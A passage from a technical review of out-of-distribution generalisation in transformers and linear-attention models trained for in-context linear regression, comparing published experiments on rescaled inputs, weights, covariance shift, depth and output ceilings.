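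The pattern also counts against the popular guess that the model runs gradient descent internally. Gradient descent finds the least-squares weights by starting from zero and correcting them repeatedly. Each step multiplies the remaining error in a given direction by 1 − ηs, where s is the mean square of the inputs in that direction and η is the step size. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that a model trained to write out its successive weight estimates can handle a new input covariance, provided that every such s lies safely between 0 and 2/η. With a step size of 1, which suits the training inputs, doubling the inputs makes s equal to 4 and triples the error at each step. Shrinking them to a third makes s equal to 1/9, so the error falls slowly but never exceeds the error from predicting zero. The transformer of Garg and colleagues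 instead handles doubled inputs and fails on small ones, so it is not running plain gradient descent with a fixed step size.

### Model size and random seeds

Garg and colleagues tested whether larger models are more accurate on inputs from a different distribution by training transformers with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters on problems in 10 to 50 dimensions. They trained each configuration three times with different random seeds and compared errors on prompts with twice as many examples as dimensions.

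Skewed inputs and orthant prompts were particularly difficult in the higher dimensions. In most cases a larger model reduced the error on them considerably, even where the absolute improvement on ordinary prompts was small. This suggests that the error plateaus on skewed inputs because the model's approximation is imperfect, and that more capacity improves it, although the experiments don't show whether the plateau would ever disappear.

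Garg and colleagues found no clear trend with model size when the inputs had a different scale than in training. Even the smallest model reached the best possible error of 1 on queries orthogonal to all the examples in the prompt.

Models that differed only in their seed had similar errors on ordinary prompts and on most changed ones. However, their errors varied widely on skewed and orthant prompts in 30 or more dimensions, and on prompts with rescaled inputs even in 10. This is direct evidence that the training loss leaves some behaviour outside the training distribution undetermined. An error of 0.30 or 0.58 for a rescaled prompt therefore depends partly on the training run, and another run of the same program could give a noticeably different number.

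### Shifted inputs and a simpler architecture

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz moved the inputs much further from the training distribution. They trained on 10-dimensional standard normal inputs, then shifted the mean of every coordinate to 2 (a "mild" shift) or 4 (a "severe" one). They ran each test without label noise, where the ideal answer is still least squares, and with noise of variance 1, where it is still ridge regression.

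Even the mild shift is large. It raises the typical length of an input from about 3.2 to 7.1, and only about one training input in four million is that long. Under the severe shift, the typical length is 13. The inputs also become much larger along the direction of the shift than in other directions. Their mean square along it is 41 in the mild case and 161 in the severe case, compared with 1 in each perpendicular direction.

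Ahuja and Lopez-Paz wanted to know whether transformers are special in this respect. They compared two of them, with 12 and 16 layers, to a simpler design made of multilayer perceptrons, which are plain feed-forward networks without attention. It predicts

$$\psi\!\left(\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi(x_i,y_i)\right),\;x_{\mathrm{query}}\right)$$

where φ, ρ and ψ are such networks. The first turns each example into a list of numbers. The program averages these lists, ρ converts the average into an estimate of the weights, and ψ combines the estimate with the query. Because an average does not depend on order, the prediction stays the same however one arranges the examples. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained versions with 4 to 26 layers.

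This architecture seems well suited to the problem, since the Bayes predictor also ignores the order of the examples, and large enough networks of this form should be able to represent that predictor. On ordinary prompts, the set-based networks learned from the examples, but the transformers came closer to least squares. Under the mild shift, the transformers' error grew gradually, while the set-based networks became more erratic. Under the severe shift, neither type learned from the examples. The results were the same with and without label noise.

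Chen and colleagues propose building models that are indifferent to the order of the examples, so that they behave well outside the training support. In this comparison, the set-based networks had that property by construction and still did worse than transformers without it. The two designs differ in many other ways, so the experiment shows that the property is not enough, but not that it is useless.

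Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also found, for both architectures, that a model's rank on ordinary prompts did not predict its rank on prompts with shifted inputs. Choosing the model with the lowest validation error therefore does not ensure good performance on shifted inputs.

Their conclusions sound more pessimistic than those of Garg and colleagues, but the measurements are compatible, and most of the difference comes from how far each group moved the inputs. The mild shift lengthens inputs by a factor of about 2.2, and Garg and colleagues' transformer also remained fairly accurate when its inputs doubled in length. The severe shift lengthens inputs by a factor of 4.1, more than any factor Garg and colleagues tried.

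### Later tests of the early optimism

Kwon, Xu and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, cite the robustness that Garg and colleagues found but still consider it unclear whether in-context learning can extend beyond its training distribution. A more recent experiment in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* gives some reason for caution. In this 10-dimensional nonlinear regression task, every input coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1 during training. When Naim, Bolte and Asher widened this range at test time and left the target function unchanged, the error grew substantially, even relative to the size of the labels.

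Naim and colleagues also plotted single predictions as the inputs moved beyond the training range. The predictions followed the true function inside the range, then levelled off at a fixed upper or lower limit regardless of the examples in the prompt. This is partly because of final normalisation, a standard component that rescales the network's last internal vector before the output layer reads it. Rescaling limits the vector's length, which in turn limits the size of the prediction. A linear function's values have no such limit, so every transformer with this component must fail on large enough inputs.

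The ceiling that final normalisation places on output size does not necessarily matter at moderate scales. The GPT-2 architecture that Garg and colleagues used also has final normalisation. When its inputs are tripled, the labels are typically about 13 in size, and the model's predictions are typically off by 3.4. A model whose outputs could not exceed 4.5, the typical size of a training label, would make far larger errors. A ceiling also cannot explain why the model fails on small inputs.

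The widened-range experiment differs from the earlier ones because its target is nonlinear and its training inputs stop at ±1, whereas normally distributed inputs have no such boundary. It therefore confirms that good in-context learning can break down when inputs spread out, but it doesn't overturn the findings on linear prompts. Those findings still support extrapolation to unusual queries, to inputs in a subspace and, less exactly, to doubled inputs, but not to inputs at a third of their usual size. Under skew, they support it only up to about 10 examples.

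All these models saw a single input distribution during their main training, and the loss did not reward adjusting to others. In a simplified model that can be solved exactly, *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) finds that after training on one covariance, the error grows at every depth as the test covariance rotates away from it. To remedy this, the paper proposes randomly rotating the covariance for each training prompt, which encourages the model to learn a more general algorithm.

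## Why a linear-attention model cannot adjust to a new input covariance

A single layer of linear attention trained for in-context regression is simple enough that Zhang and colleagues can prove what it computes after training, and a formula gives its response to new inputs. The trained layer is accurate for one input covariance, the matrix that describes how the inputs vary and correlate, but inaccurate for others.

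### What one layer computes

An attention layer compares the query with every example and adds up information from the examples according to how well they match. A standard transformer passes the match scores through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention uses the raw scores. With M examples in the prompt, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i\,\big(x_{\mathrm{query}}^\top G\,x_i\big)=x_{\mathrm{query}}^\top\,G\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i x_i\right)$$

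Each example contributes its label times a similarity score between its input and the query. Training adjusts only the matrix G, because the layer's other parameters either never affect the prediction or start at zero in this analysis and stay there.

The training prompts have N examples each, with standard normal weights, exact labels, and normal inputs with mean zero and a fixed covariance Λ. The loss counts only the error on the query. Zhang and colleagues replace the finite training run with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss averaged over all possible prompts. This loss is not convex, because the layer stores G as the product of a matrix and a number, so descent could in principle get stuck. They prove that from a suitable small starting point it still reaches a global minimum, where

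$$G=\Gamma^{-1},\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\,I$$

and tr(Λ) is the sum of the input variances.

To derive the formula, let Ŝ be the prompt's own covariance, the average of x_i x_iᵀ over its examples. Since the labels are exact, the average of y_i x_i equals Ŝw, so the layer estimates the weights as GŜw. Ŝ varies from prompt to prompt while G stays fixed, and the squared error is smallest on average when G = E[Ŝ](E[Ŝ²])⁻¹. For normal inputs, E[Ŝ] = Λ and E[Ŝ²] = ΓΛ, so G = Γ⁻¹.

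This layer is much less accurate at regression than a full transformer. With 20 dimensions, Λ = I and 40 examples in training, Γ is 1.525 times the identity, so the layer shrinks its estimates by about a third. Its normalised error on ordinary 40-example prompts is 0.34, while the transformer of Garg and colleagues reaches 0.0006. Unlimited test examples would lower the layer's error only to 0.12, because the shrinkage is fixed in the parameters. Zhang and colleagues bound the error by the sum of two terms, which fall as 1/M and 1/N². The estimate approaches w only when both lengths grow, because Γ and Ŝ then both approach Λ.

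### A stored inverse in place of a computed one

Least squares starts from the same average:

$$\hat w_{\mathrm{LS}}=\hat S^{-1}\left(\frac1M\sum_i y_ix_i\right),\qquad \hat w_{\mathrm{attention}}=\Gamma^{-1}\left(\frac1M\sum_i y_ix_i\right)$$

The linear-attention layer and least squares differ in a single matrix. Least squares inverts the current prompt's covariance, while the layer applies an inverse stored during training.

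Suppose the inputs now have covariance Λ′. The average of y_i x_i is still Ŝw, but with many examples Ŝ approaches Λ′, while Γ stays close to Λ if the training prompts were long. The estimate therefore approaches

$$\hat w\to\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda' w$$

which equals w for every w only if the covariance has not changed.

If Λ = I, Λ′ = diag(4, 1/4) and w = (1, 1), the estimate is (4, 1/4), so the weights are off by 3 and −3/4. For a query with the new covariance, the expected squared error is 4 × 3² + ¼ × (3/4)², or about 36. Always predicting zero would give an error of 4 + 1/4 = 4.25. More examples don't help, because they only bring the estimate closer to (4, 1/4).

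The layer carries over the distribution of the inputs from training, which the Bayes predictor ignores. Its behavior is not collapse toward the prior, since the prior contains the true weights and they fit the examples exactly, and it is not extrapolation either. Erratic failure is the remaining category, although the errors here are perfectly regular.

The result is consistent with the theorem of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, which formally covers any new inputs when the training inputs are normal. The theorem requires the lowest possible training loss, and the layer doesn't reach it with prompts of ordinary length. The layer approaches that loss as prompts get longer, but the covariance can be estimated almost exactly from such prompts, so a prompt with covariance Λ′ becomes practically impossible under the training distribution, and in the limit the theorem doesn't cover it.

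Multiplying all inputs by c multiplies the covariance by c² and therefore the estimated weights by c². Zhang and colleagues point out that least squares does not have this problem and that the transformer of Garg and colleagues also fails on rescaled inputs, though the two failures are only loosely similar. The table compares error ratios for the layer, with Λ = I and long prompts, with those calculated earlier for that transformer with 40 examples. Each ratio is the squared error divided by the squared error of always answering zero.

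| Factor on all inputs | One linear-attention layer | Transformer of Garg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.79 | 2.7 |
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.06 |

The formula shows how an accurate regressor can depend on its training covariance, but it doesn't explain the transformer's particular errors, because the layer does worst on large inputs and the transformer does worst on small ones.

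### Why new weights and new queries do little harm

As long as the inputs keep the covariance Λ, the stored inverse is correct for any weight vector, including those that are very rare under the prior. The prediction is also linear in the labels, so multiplying the labels by a constant multiplies the prediction by the same constant.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the layer's error approaches that of the best linear predictor as both prompt lengths grow, even if the labels are noisy or come from a curved function. Zero-mean noise independent of the inputs adds an average of noise times input, which shrinks toward zero. For a curved function, Λ⁻¹E[xy] is the weight vector of the best linear fit.

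Short training prompts weaken this tolerance. The term tr(Λ)/N in Γ acts like a ridge penalty, although the training data had no noise, and it shrinks the weights most in directions where the inputs vary little. With Λ = diag(4, 1/4) and N = 40, the layer keeps 95 percent of the first weight but only 69 percent of the second. Test functions that depend mainly on the second input would have larger relative errors than the training functions did.

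The layer also predicts well on a query from a new distribution when the prompt is long, because Λ⁻¹Ŝw is then close to w, whatever the query. If Λ = I and the query is orthogonal to every example input, the layer predicts zero. The transformer of Garg and colleagues also predicted nearly zero for orthogonal queries.

The linear-attention layer and the transformer give different predictions when a short prompt contains the answer. If the prompt has 10 examples in 20 dimensions and the query repeats one of the inputs, the transformer reproduces that example's label almost exactly. A linear-attention layer trained on 40-example prompts predicts about 1.9 times the correct label on average, because the repeated example's similarity to the query is so large. Linear attention therefore tolerates new queries only when the examples are numerous and unrelated to the query.

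### Training on many covariances

A single linear-attention layer cannot adjust to each prompt's covariance even when the covariance varies during training. Zhang and colleagues gave each training prompt its own diagonal covariance matrix with independent random variances. They prove that gradient flow again reaches a global minimum, but the layer still has to multiply by one fixed matrix. It therefore cannot invert each prompt's own covariance, which would give a lower loss.

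Suppose the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the prompts are long. For an input coordinate with variance λ, a layer with multiplier g estimates the weight as gλ times its true value, and the error from that coordinate is proportional to λ(gλ − 1)². Averaged over λ, this is smallest when

$$g=\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb E[\lambda^3]}=\frac{2}{6}=\frac13$$

The estimate is then right only for coordinates with a variance of exactly 3, and just 5 percent of coordinates have a variance of 3 or more. The prediction averaged over covariances is a third of the correct value.

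The normalised error is also 1/3, even with unlimited examples. A layer trained only on the identity covariance would have an error of 3 on the same prompts, three times that of always answering zero. Varied training reduces the error by making the layer's predictions smaller, but the layer still can't adjust to the prompt's covariance.

Zhang and colleagues also trained deep transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, following Garg and colleagues' procedure with 20-dimensional inputs and prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. They trained some models only on the identity covariance and others on the random diagonal ones. They then tested the models on random covariances multiplied by 1, 4 or 9, averaging each error over 64 covariances with 64 prompts for each.

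The deep models trained on the identity covariance handled random covariances at the original scale, where the single layer fails, but they failed when the variances were 4 or 9 times larger. Models trained on random covariances did better at these larger scales but still didn't match least squares at 9 times the variance.

Training on random covariances exposed these models to a wider range of inputs, but the hardest test still went beyond that range, which may explain part of the remaining gap. A training run of this length draws about 640 million coordinate variances, and the largest of that many exponential draws is typically around 20. When the variances are 9 times larger, nearly nine in ten test prompts contain a coordinate whose variance exceeds 20, compared with about one in eight when they are 4 times larger.

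### The same failure with vector-valued labels

*In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to vector labels. Each prompt has a hidden invertible matrix A, and a single linear-attention layer has to predict the label A⁻¹x of a new input x. If the training matrices were varied enough, the layer's prediction approaches A⁻¹Λ′Λ⁻¹x as the prompt gets longer. The factor Λ′Λ⁻¹ is the same mismatch between the training covariance Λ and the new covariance Λ′.

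They bound the error for a new covariance by three terms, up to a constant factor:

$$\text{error on familiar inputs}\;+\;\|\Lambda-\Lambda'\|\;+\;\frac1M\,\|U-W\|$$

Here ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and the columns of W and U are the principal directions of the old and new inputs. More data shrinks the outer terms but not the middle one. If the training matrices meet a diversity condition, the corresponding bound for new matrices A has no term that persists as data grows.

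The formula for the prediction shows that the error stays positive whenever Λ′ differs from Λ. The upper bound alone doesn't prove this, even though it stays positive too. The bound is also loose for large changes in covariance. In one dimension, the exact error grows roughly with the cube of the new variance, so the constant in front of the middle term must grow with Λ′.

Cole and colleagues tested this with 10-dimensional problems, training on 5,000 matrices with 2,000 examples each. When they drew the test matrices from other distributions, the error nearly matched the usual error as the test prompts grew longer. When they instead gave every pair of input coordinates the same correlation ρ, the layer failed to generalise.

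Every coordinate still has variance 1 in that test, so standardising each coordinate separately wouldn't have helped. If ρ = 0.5, the variance is 5.5 along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, and 0.5 in every perpendicular direction. If A is the identity, the layer then predicts 5.5 times the correct value along the diagonal and half the correct value in the perpendicular directions.

Their other test concerns a differential equation in which a source term f determines a solution u. The prompt contains pairs of sources and solutions, each represented by 32 numbers, and the layer has to solve the equation for a new source. Under a task shift, which changes the coefficients of the equation, the error fell as the prompt grew longer. The layer failed under a covariate shift, which changes the distribution of the sources, even for the equations it was trained on.

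### What more layers can add

Adding softmax would not let a single linear-attention layer adjust to a new input covariance. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, prove that in very long prompts the output of a softmax layer also depends on the examples only through their covariance. For normally distributed inputs, this output approaches the linear-attention formula, up to a constant, as the prompt grows. With weights chosen by hand, the layer multiplies by the covariance, as linear attention does, but never inverts it.

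Adding layers is a more promising remedy. A later layer can subtract the current estimate's predictions from the labels and fit the remainder, which amounts to another step of gradient descent. If every layer uses the same matrix G, the error in the estimate of w after L layers is (I − GŜ)ᴸw, which shrinks toward zero as L grows for a range of covariances.

A deep model trained on only one covariance doesn't gain this flexibility. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* derives the error of such a model for long prompts. Each layer applies the stored inverse Λ⁻¹ in full, so after L layers the error in the estimated weights is (I − Λ⁻¹Λ′)ᴸw. In the example with Λ′ = diag(4, 1/4), every layer multiplies the error in the first weight by −3 and the error in the second by 3/4. The squared error rises from about 36 with one layer to 324 with two and 2,916 with three. One layer is enough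 for long prompts with a fixed covariance, so extra depth can't lower that training loss. When each training prompt has a different, randomly rotated covariance, depth does lower the loss, even with unlimited examples.

The number of layers a model needs depends on the method the layers carry out and on κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest input variance the model must handle. The table gives the number of steps needed to bring the error in every direction below 1 percent from a well-chosen starting point.

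| Method | κ = 16 | κ = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| The same gradient step in every layer | 37 | 922 |
| Gradient steps of varying size (Chebyshev iteration) | 11 | 53 |
| Newton iteration for the inverse | 6 | 10 |

Unlike the single layer, the Newton iteration can compute an approximate inverse of the prompt's own covariance, Ŝ. It starts from a rough guess B and repeatedly replaces B with 2B − BŜB. If BŜ equals 1 − e in some direction, it equals 1 − e² after the next step, so an error of 10 percent becomes 1 percent and then 0.01 percent.

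Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, prove that these growth rates are close to the best possible. The depth must grow in proportion to √κ if the layers correct the labels but leave the inputs unchanged, and in proportion to log κ if they may also transform the inputs. Chebyshev iteration achieves the first rate, and Newton iteration achieves the second in a construction by Fu and colleagues. No fixed depth is enough for every covariance. For any stack of L layers that leave the inputs unchanged, scaling the examples by some factor between 1 and 36L² puts the prediction off by at least a quarter. These limits apply to linear attention and to attention with a simple threshold function (ReLU), not to full transformers.

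Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Suppose the covariance is s times the identity, training uses only s = 1 and s = 8, and the model has two layers with separate step sizes of 1 and 1/8. The missing fraction of w is (1 − s)(1 − s/8), which is zero at both training values. At s = 4.5, between the two training values, it is −1.53, so the model does worse than one that always predicts zero. This solution already has zero training loss, so the loss can't be used to rule it out.

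Gatmiry and colleagues prove more generally that, for some training distributions, a model with separate weights in each layer can minimise the training loss perfectly and still have an error on nearby covariances that grows exponentially with depth. Looped models, which reuse the same weights in every layer, are less prone to this. Their missing fraction is (1 − gs)ᴸ, which can be zero at only one value of s, so a looped model can do well at several training values only if its error stays moderate between them. The guarantee for looped models requires training prompts that include large variances in every direction, and it covers only covariances inside a slightly narrower range than the training range.

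The experiments with trained linear-attention models agree with the theory but test only part of it. The models were trained on 10-dimensional problems with 20 examples, and the input covariance was always a multiple s of the identity. Widening the range of s from [1, 2] to [1, 4] or [1, 8] required more layers. Looped models also degraded less than models with separate weights for each layer when s moved slightly away from a few training values. Because only the overall scale of the inputs varied, the experiments did not test a covariance like diag(4, 1/4), in which the variance differs between directions.

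*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) cites work by von Oswald and colleagues in which other transformers trained on regression approximate gradient descent and can learn to correct for curvature step by step, which is a move toward computing an inverse. Zhang and colleagues measured only prediction errors in their GPT-2 experiments, so it is unknown whether those networks approximately invert each prompt's covariance or use another method suited to the covariances common in training. Their failure at 9 times the variance fits both explanations, since an approximate inverse built from a fixed number of layers also has a limited range.

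## Weight vectors of unusual size

Garg and colleagues also multiplied the weights by a fixed factor without changing the inputs. With 40 examples, their transformer's error was 0.0006 at the original scale, 0.0012 for a factor of 1/3, 0.0008 for 1/2, 0.0016 for 2 and 0.0278 for 3. They call the model relatively robust. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, ran a similar experiment and, because the errors grew so fast with the weights, concluded that transformers do not fit lines by regression. A later paper by Naim, Bolte and Asher, *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, calls the pattern a "cliff-shaped collapse".

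### How far the experiments disagree

Both later papers study lines with an intercept, f(x) = a + bx, so each function has two weights instead of 20. Naim and colleagues train on weights from a standard normal distribution. Naim, Bolte and Asher draw weights and inputs uniformly between −1 and 1, and also study polynomials up to degree 6. Each group then multiplies the spread of the weights by a factor c of up to 10.

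The published errors are on different scales. Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by the dimension and report it at 40 examples, while the line experiments' figures are raw squared errors averaged over prompts with 2 to 40 examples. Dividing each error by the error from always answering zero makes them roughly comparable.

| | 20 weights, normal prior | Line, normal prior | Line, uniform prior |
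|---|---|---|---|
| Largest factor tested | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Error of always answering zero, original scale | 1 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Model's share of the zero error at c = 3 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Model's share of the zero error at c = 10 | not tested | 0.37 | 0.65 |

At a factor of 3, both models with a normal prior are still accurate. The line experiment gives a somewhat larger share, but it also includes very short prompts, where small errors in reading the examples matter more. The severe failures occur at factors that Garg and colleagues did not test, and with the uniform prior.

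Their own results look even better by this measure than in the raw figures, if the published errors are again not corrected for the size of the labels. Doubling the weights lowers the share slightly, from 0.0006 to 0.0004. Tripling them raises it to 0.003, so a typical prediction is off by about 6 percent of a typical label. Nearly all tripled weight vectors lie outside the sampled region, so the model has to extrapolate to make these predictions.

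Tripling the weight vector, however, keeps the labels within the range seen in training. A typical label is then about 13, and the largest label in a training run of this length is around 35. Tripling the inputs instead produces labels of exactly the same size but about 20 times the error, so having labels in the training range is not enough for accuracy, though it may help.

### Large weights under a normal prior

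Without noise, the Bayes predictor for a normal prior is least squares, which recovers any line exactly from two examples. Every error that Naim and colleagues measured is therefore a departure from both Bayes' rule and least squares. Their 12-layer model has an error of 0.3 at c = 3, 2.9 at c = 5, 11.9 at c = 7 and 73.5 at c = 10. Always predicting zero at c = 10 gives an error of 199.

A low training error does not guarantee a low error on more widely spread normal weights, because the ratio of their density to the training density has no upper limit. In 32 million training draws, the longest pair (a, b) has a length of about 5.9. The share of test pairs beyond that length is about 1 percent at c = 2, 15 percent at c = 3, 50 percent at c = 5 and 84 percent at c = 10. At c = 5, the model's error is only 6 percent of the zero error, even though half of the test pairs are longer than any in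 training. The model continues to approximate least squares for some distance beyond the training draws, but fails to do so farther out.

Larger models have lower error on large weight vectors. When the weights are scaled by c = 10, the error is 153 for one layer with a single attention head, 88 for six layers, 73.5 for 12 and 65 for 18. On ordinary lines, the 12-layer transformer is much more precise than averaging the labels of the three nearest examples. Averaging overtakes it at about c = 3, though, and has an error of only 4.0 at c = 10. Averaging is scale equivariant, so its error stays near 2 percent of the error from predicting zero, whatever the value of c.

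Naim and colleagues infer that their models do not perform linear regression. The errors show that the models do not match least squares at every scale, but the models could still approximate it over a limited range.

### Large weights under a uniform prior

With a uniform prior and slightly noisy labels, the Bayes predictor uses the nearest line the prior allows, so comparing a model trained on that prior with least squares is the wrong way to judge whether the model is Bayesian.

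The error of the Bayes predictor is easy to work out, although neither paper does so. Assume many examples, label noise that shrinks to zero, and inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1]. Because the inputs average zero, the nearest allowed line has each weight clamped separately: a weight of 4 becomes 1, and a weight of 0.5 stays as it is. For a weight drawn evenly between −c and c, the mean squared amount cut off is (c − 1)³/(3c). An error in the intercept counts in full and an error in the slope counts one third, since x² averages 1/3. The total is

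$$\frac{(c-1)^3}{3c}\left(1+\frac13\right)=\frac{4(c-1)^3}{9c}$$

A predictor that always answers zero has an error of 4c²/9, so the clamped predictor's error is (1 − 1/c)³ times as large. The table lists these values next to the errors that Naim, Bolte and Asher measured.

| Factor c | Transformer's error | Clamped Bayes error | Transformer's share of zero error | Clamped share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
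| 2 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 1.19 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 5.69 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 10.36 | 13.7 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 32.4 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The transformer does better than clamped Bayes at every factor, and at c = 2 its error is less than a fifth as large. This comparison depends little on the assumptions about noise and prompt length. The clamped line is the closest allowed line to the true one, so no method that always predicts with an allowed line can have a lower expected error. The posterior mean under the uniform prior is always an allowed line, because an average of weights between −1 and 1 is also between −1 and 1. At least some of the transformer's predictions must therefore be ones that no line in the prior would give.

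The steep rise in the error is therefore weak evidence of an architectural defect. The error of clamped Bayes is also zero at c = 1 and rises faster. Naim, Bolte and Asher note that the error curves look alike for polynomials of every degree from 1 to 6, which they would not expect from a regression algorithm. Clamping also produces similar curves, because cutting each coefficient back to ±1 leaves a share of (1 − 1/c)³ at every degree.

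The comparison depends on assuming slightly noisy labels. If we instead assumed exact labels and rare larger weights, Bayes' rule would return the true line, and all the errors in the table would count as failures.

Bayes' rule itself also fails on rescaled weights when the prior is a finite list of weight vectors. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on 20-dimensional regression problems with weights drawn from short lists of vectors, all of length √20. On ordinary prompts with noisy labels, the transformers' predictions were closer to the exact posterior mean than to any other method they compared. When such a prompt comes from a listed vector multiplied by c, the original is still the nearest vector on the list, so with enough examples the posterior mean predicts as if the weights had not been scaled. Its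 normalised error is then (c − 1)², which is 4 for tripled weights, compared with 9 for always predicting zero. Pathak and colleagues report that their transformer was fairly sensitive to weight scaling and that the posterior mean behaved similarly.

### A ceiling on the size of predictions

Naim and colleagues plotted individual predictions to see how the models fail on lines. In all their models, the predictions stay between two limits, which they call boundary values. This is clearest in a model trained with weights and inputs drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, where the largest possible label is 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. Given examples of f(x) = 9x, the model follows the line well while the labels lie between −30 and 30, but outside that range its predictions level off near those limits. Given f(x) = 40x + 40, many of whose labels lie far beyond the limits, it makes constant or chaotic predictions.

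The slope of 9 is outside this prior, which stops at 5. At x = 3, least squares predicts 27 and the nearest line in the prior predicts 15. The model stays close to the true line. It can extrapolate to steeper lines than the prior allows until the labels become too large, when its predictions level off at a ceiling. It fails erratically on prompts whose labels are far past that ceiling.

Naim and colleagues conjecture that the model memorises the largest and smallest labels of its training run. This fits the results for the uniform prior, but fits less well for the normal prior, where the 12-layer model's predictions level off at about ±13.7 and a six-layer model's at about ±12. A training run of 1.3 billion labels from the normal prior contains roughly 500 beyond ±13.7, the largest of them near 20. The predictions seem to level off where labels become too rare to affect the training loss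 much, rather than at the most extreme label.

A simple calculation, again absent from both papers, shows how much of the error such a ceiling could cause. Suppose a model fits every line perfectly but caps its predictions at ±2, the limits on labels when weights and inputs lie between −1 and 1. Its error would be 0.04 at c = 2, 0.46 at c = 3, 3.5 at c = 5, 9.8 at c = 7 and 26 at c = 10. The transformer's errors at the same values of c were 0.04, 0.62, 4.29, 10.36 and 27.06. Other procedures could produce similar average errors, so this match does not establish the mechanism, but a correct fit with capped predictions comes much closer to the data than clamped weights do. For the normal prior, capping predictions at ±13.7 gives an error of about 41 at c = 10, against the measured 73.5, so something else must also contribute to the error there.

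### Final normalisation and the ceiling

Naim, Bolte and Asher prove that final normalisation, which also limits predictions for large inputs, imposes a ceiling. It acts on the network's last internal vector z, which has 256 entries here:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z)=\gamma\odot\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

Here μ and s² are the mean and variance of the entries of z, ε is a small constant, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The fraction has squared length 256 · s²/(s² + ε), which is at most 256. The length of the normalised vector is therefore at most 16 times the largest absolute value of an entry of γ, plus the length of β. Since the output layer is continuous, its output is also bounded, whatever the prompt.

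A large component of the running vector can remain large through all 12 layers despite the normalisation inside the network. Each layer normalises a copy of the vector, computes an update from that copy and adds the update to the original.

The theorem proves that a ceiling exists but not that it lies anywhere near the labels on which the model fails. To find out, Naim, Bolte and Asher trained the same network without final normalisation. It was just as accurate on ordinary prompts and failed in the same way:

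| Factor c | With final normalisation | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.000004 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 5.11 |
| 7 | 10.36 | 12.18 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 35.98 |

Raising the ceiling by training a model with γ fixed at 2 did not help either. Its error at c = 10 was 38.7. Removing the normalisation from a finished model raised the error on ordinary prompts to 434, but this result is not very informative because the output layer had been trained on normalised vectors.

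The hard bound therefore cannot be the main reason for failure at these scales. More likely, the network learns to produce labels in the range where the loss rewards accuracy, and nothing in training determines what it does beyond that range. The theorem's bound would still make any such model fail once the weight vectors were large enough.

### What happens when only the labels grow

The same paper tests scale equivariance directly, by multiplying every label in an ordinary prompt by α and leaving the inputs unchanged. Naim, Bolte and Asher measure the response with the ratio

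$$r(\alpha)=\frac{\mathbb E\,\big|\hat f(x\mid\text{labels}\times\alpha)\big|}{\alpha\;\mathbb E\,\big|\hat f(x\mid\text{original labels})\big|}$$

which equals 1 for a scale-equivariant method. For the transformer it falls well below 1 as α grows, with or without final normalisation, while the squared error rises sharply. For least squares and kernel ridge regression, a smooth nonlinear version of ridge regression, it stays near 1.

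This test is cleaner than drawing new weights because the same functions appear at every scale. It shows that predictions grow too slowly, but not why, since the ratio would be below 1 both for a predictor that fits the examples correctly but caps its output and for one that doesn't use the examples at all. A low ratio also doesn't count against a Bayesian account of this model. Under the uniform prior, the Bayes predictor's answers cannot exceed 2, so its own ratio must fall toward zero as the scale grows.

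The paper also contrasts the transformer's abrupt failure with kernel methods whose errors grow smoothly. These methods are linear in the labels, so multiplying the labels by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100. For example, the squared error of kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel rises from 0.000022 at c = 1 to 0.0023 at c = 10, which is no worse relative to the size of the labels.

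### Attention that narrows to a few examples

Naim, Bolte and Asher propose a second mechanism. If the query's best match score exceeds all others by at least Δ among n positions, the softmax gives the best position a weight of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

Suppose 79 of 80 positions have equal attention scores. If the remaining position's score is 5 higher, softmax assigns it 65 percent of the total weight, and if it is 10 higher, over 99 percent. A prediction based on only one or two positions cannot take account of a whole line.

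The effective context size, one divided by the sum of the squared attention weights, measures how many positions are in use. It equals n when all n positions get equal weight and 1 when a single position gets all of it. In the first layer of the model for straight lines, it falls to an average of about 1.8 at a factor of 9, which is roughly the value for two positions that split the attention two to one.

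In this measurement, however, the examples and the line were ordinary, and only the query came from the wider range, between −9 and 9. The result shows that attention can narrow when the query is large, but not whether it also narrows when the weights are large.

For very large queries, the paper adds a derivation for one simplified attention layer without normalisation. As the query x grows, the layer's output approaches

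$$x\,a+b$$

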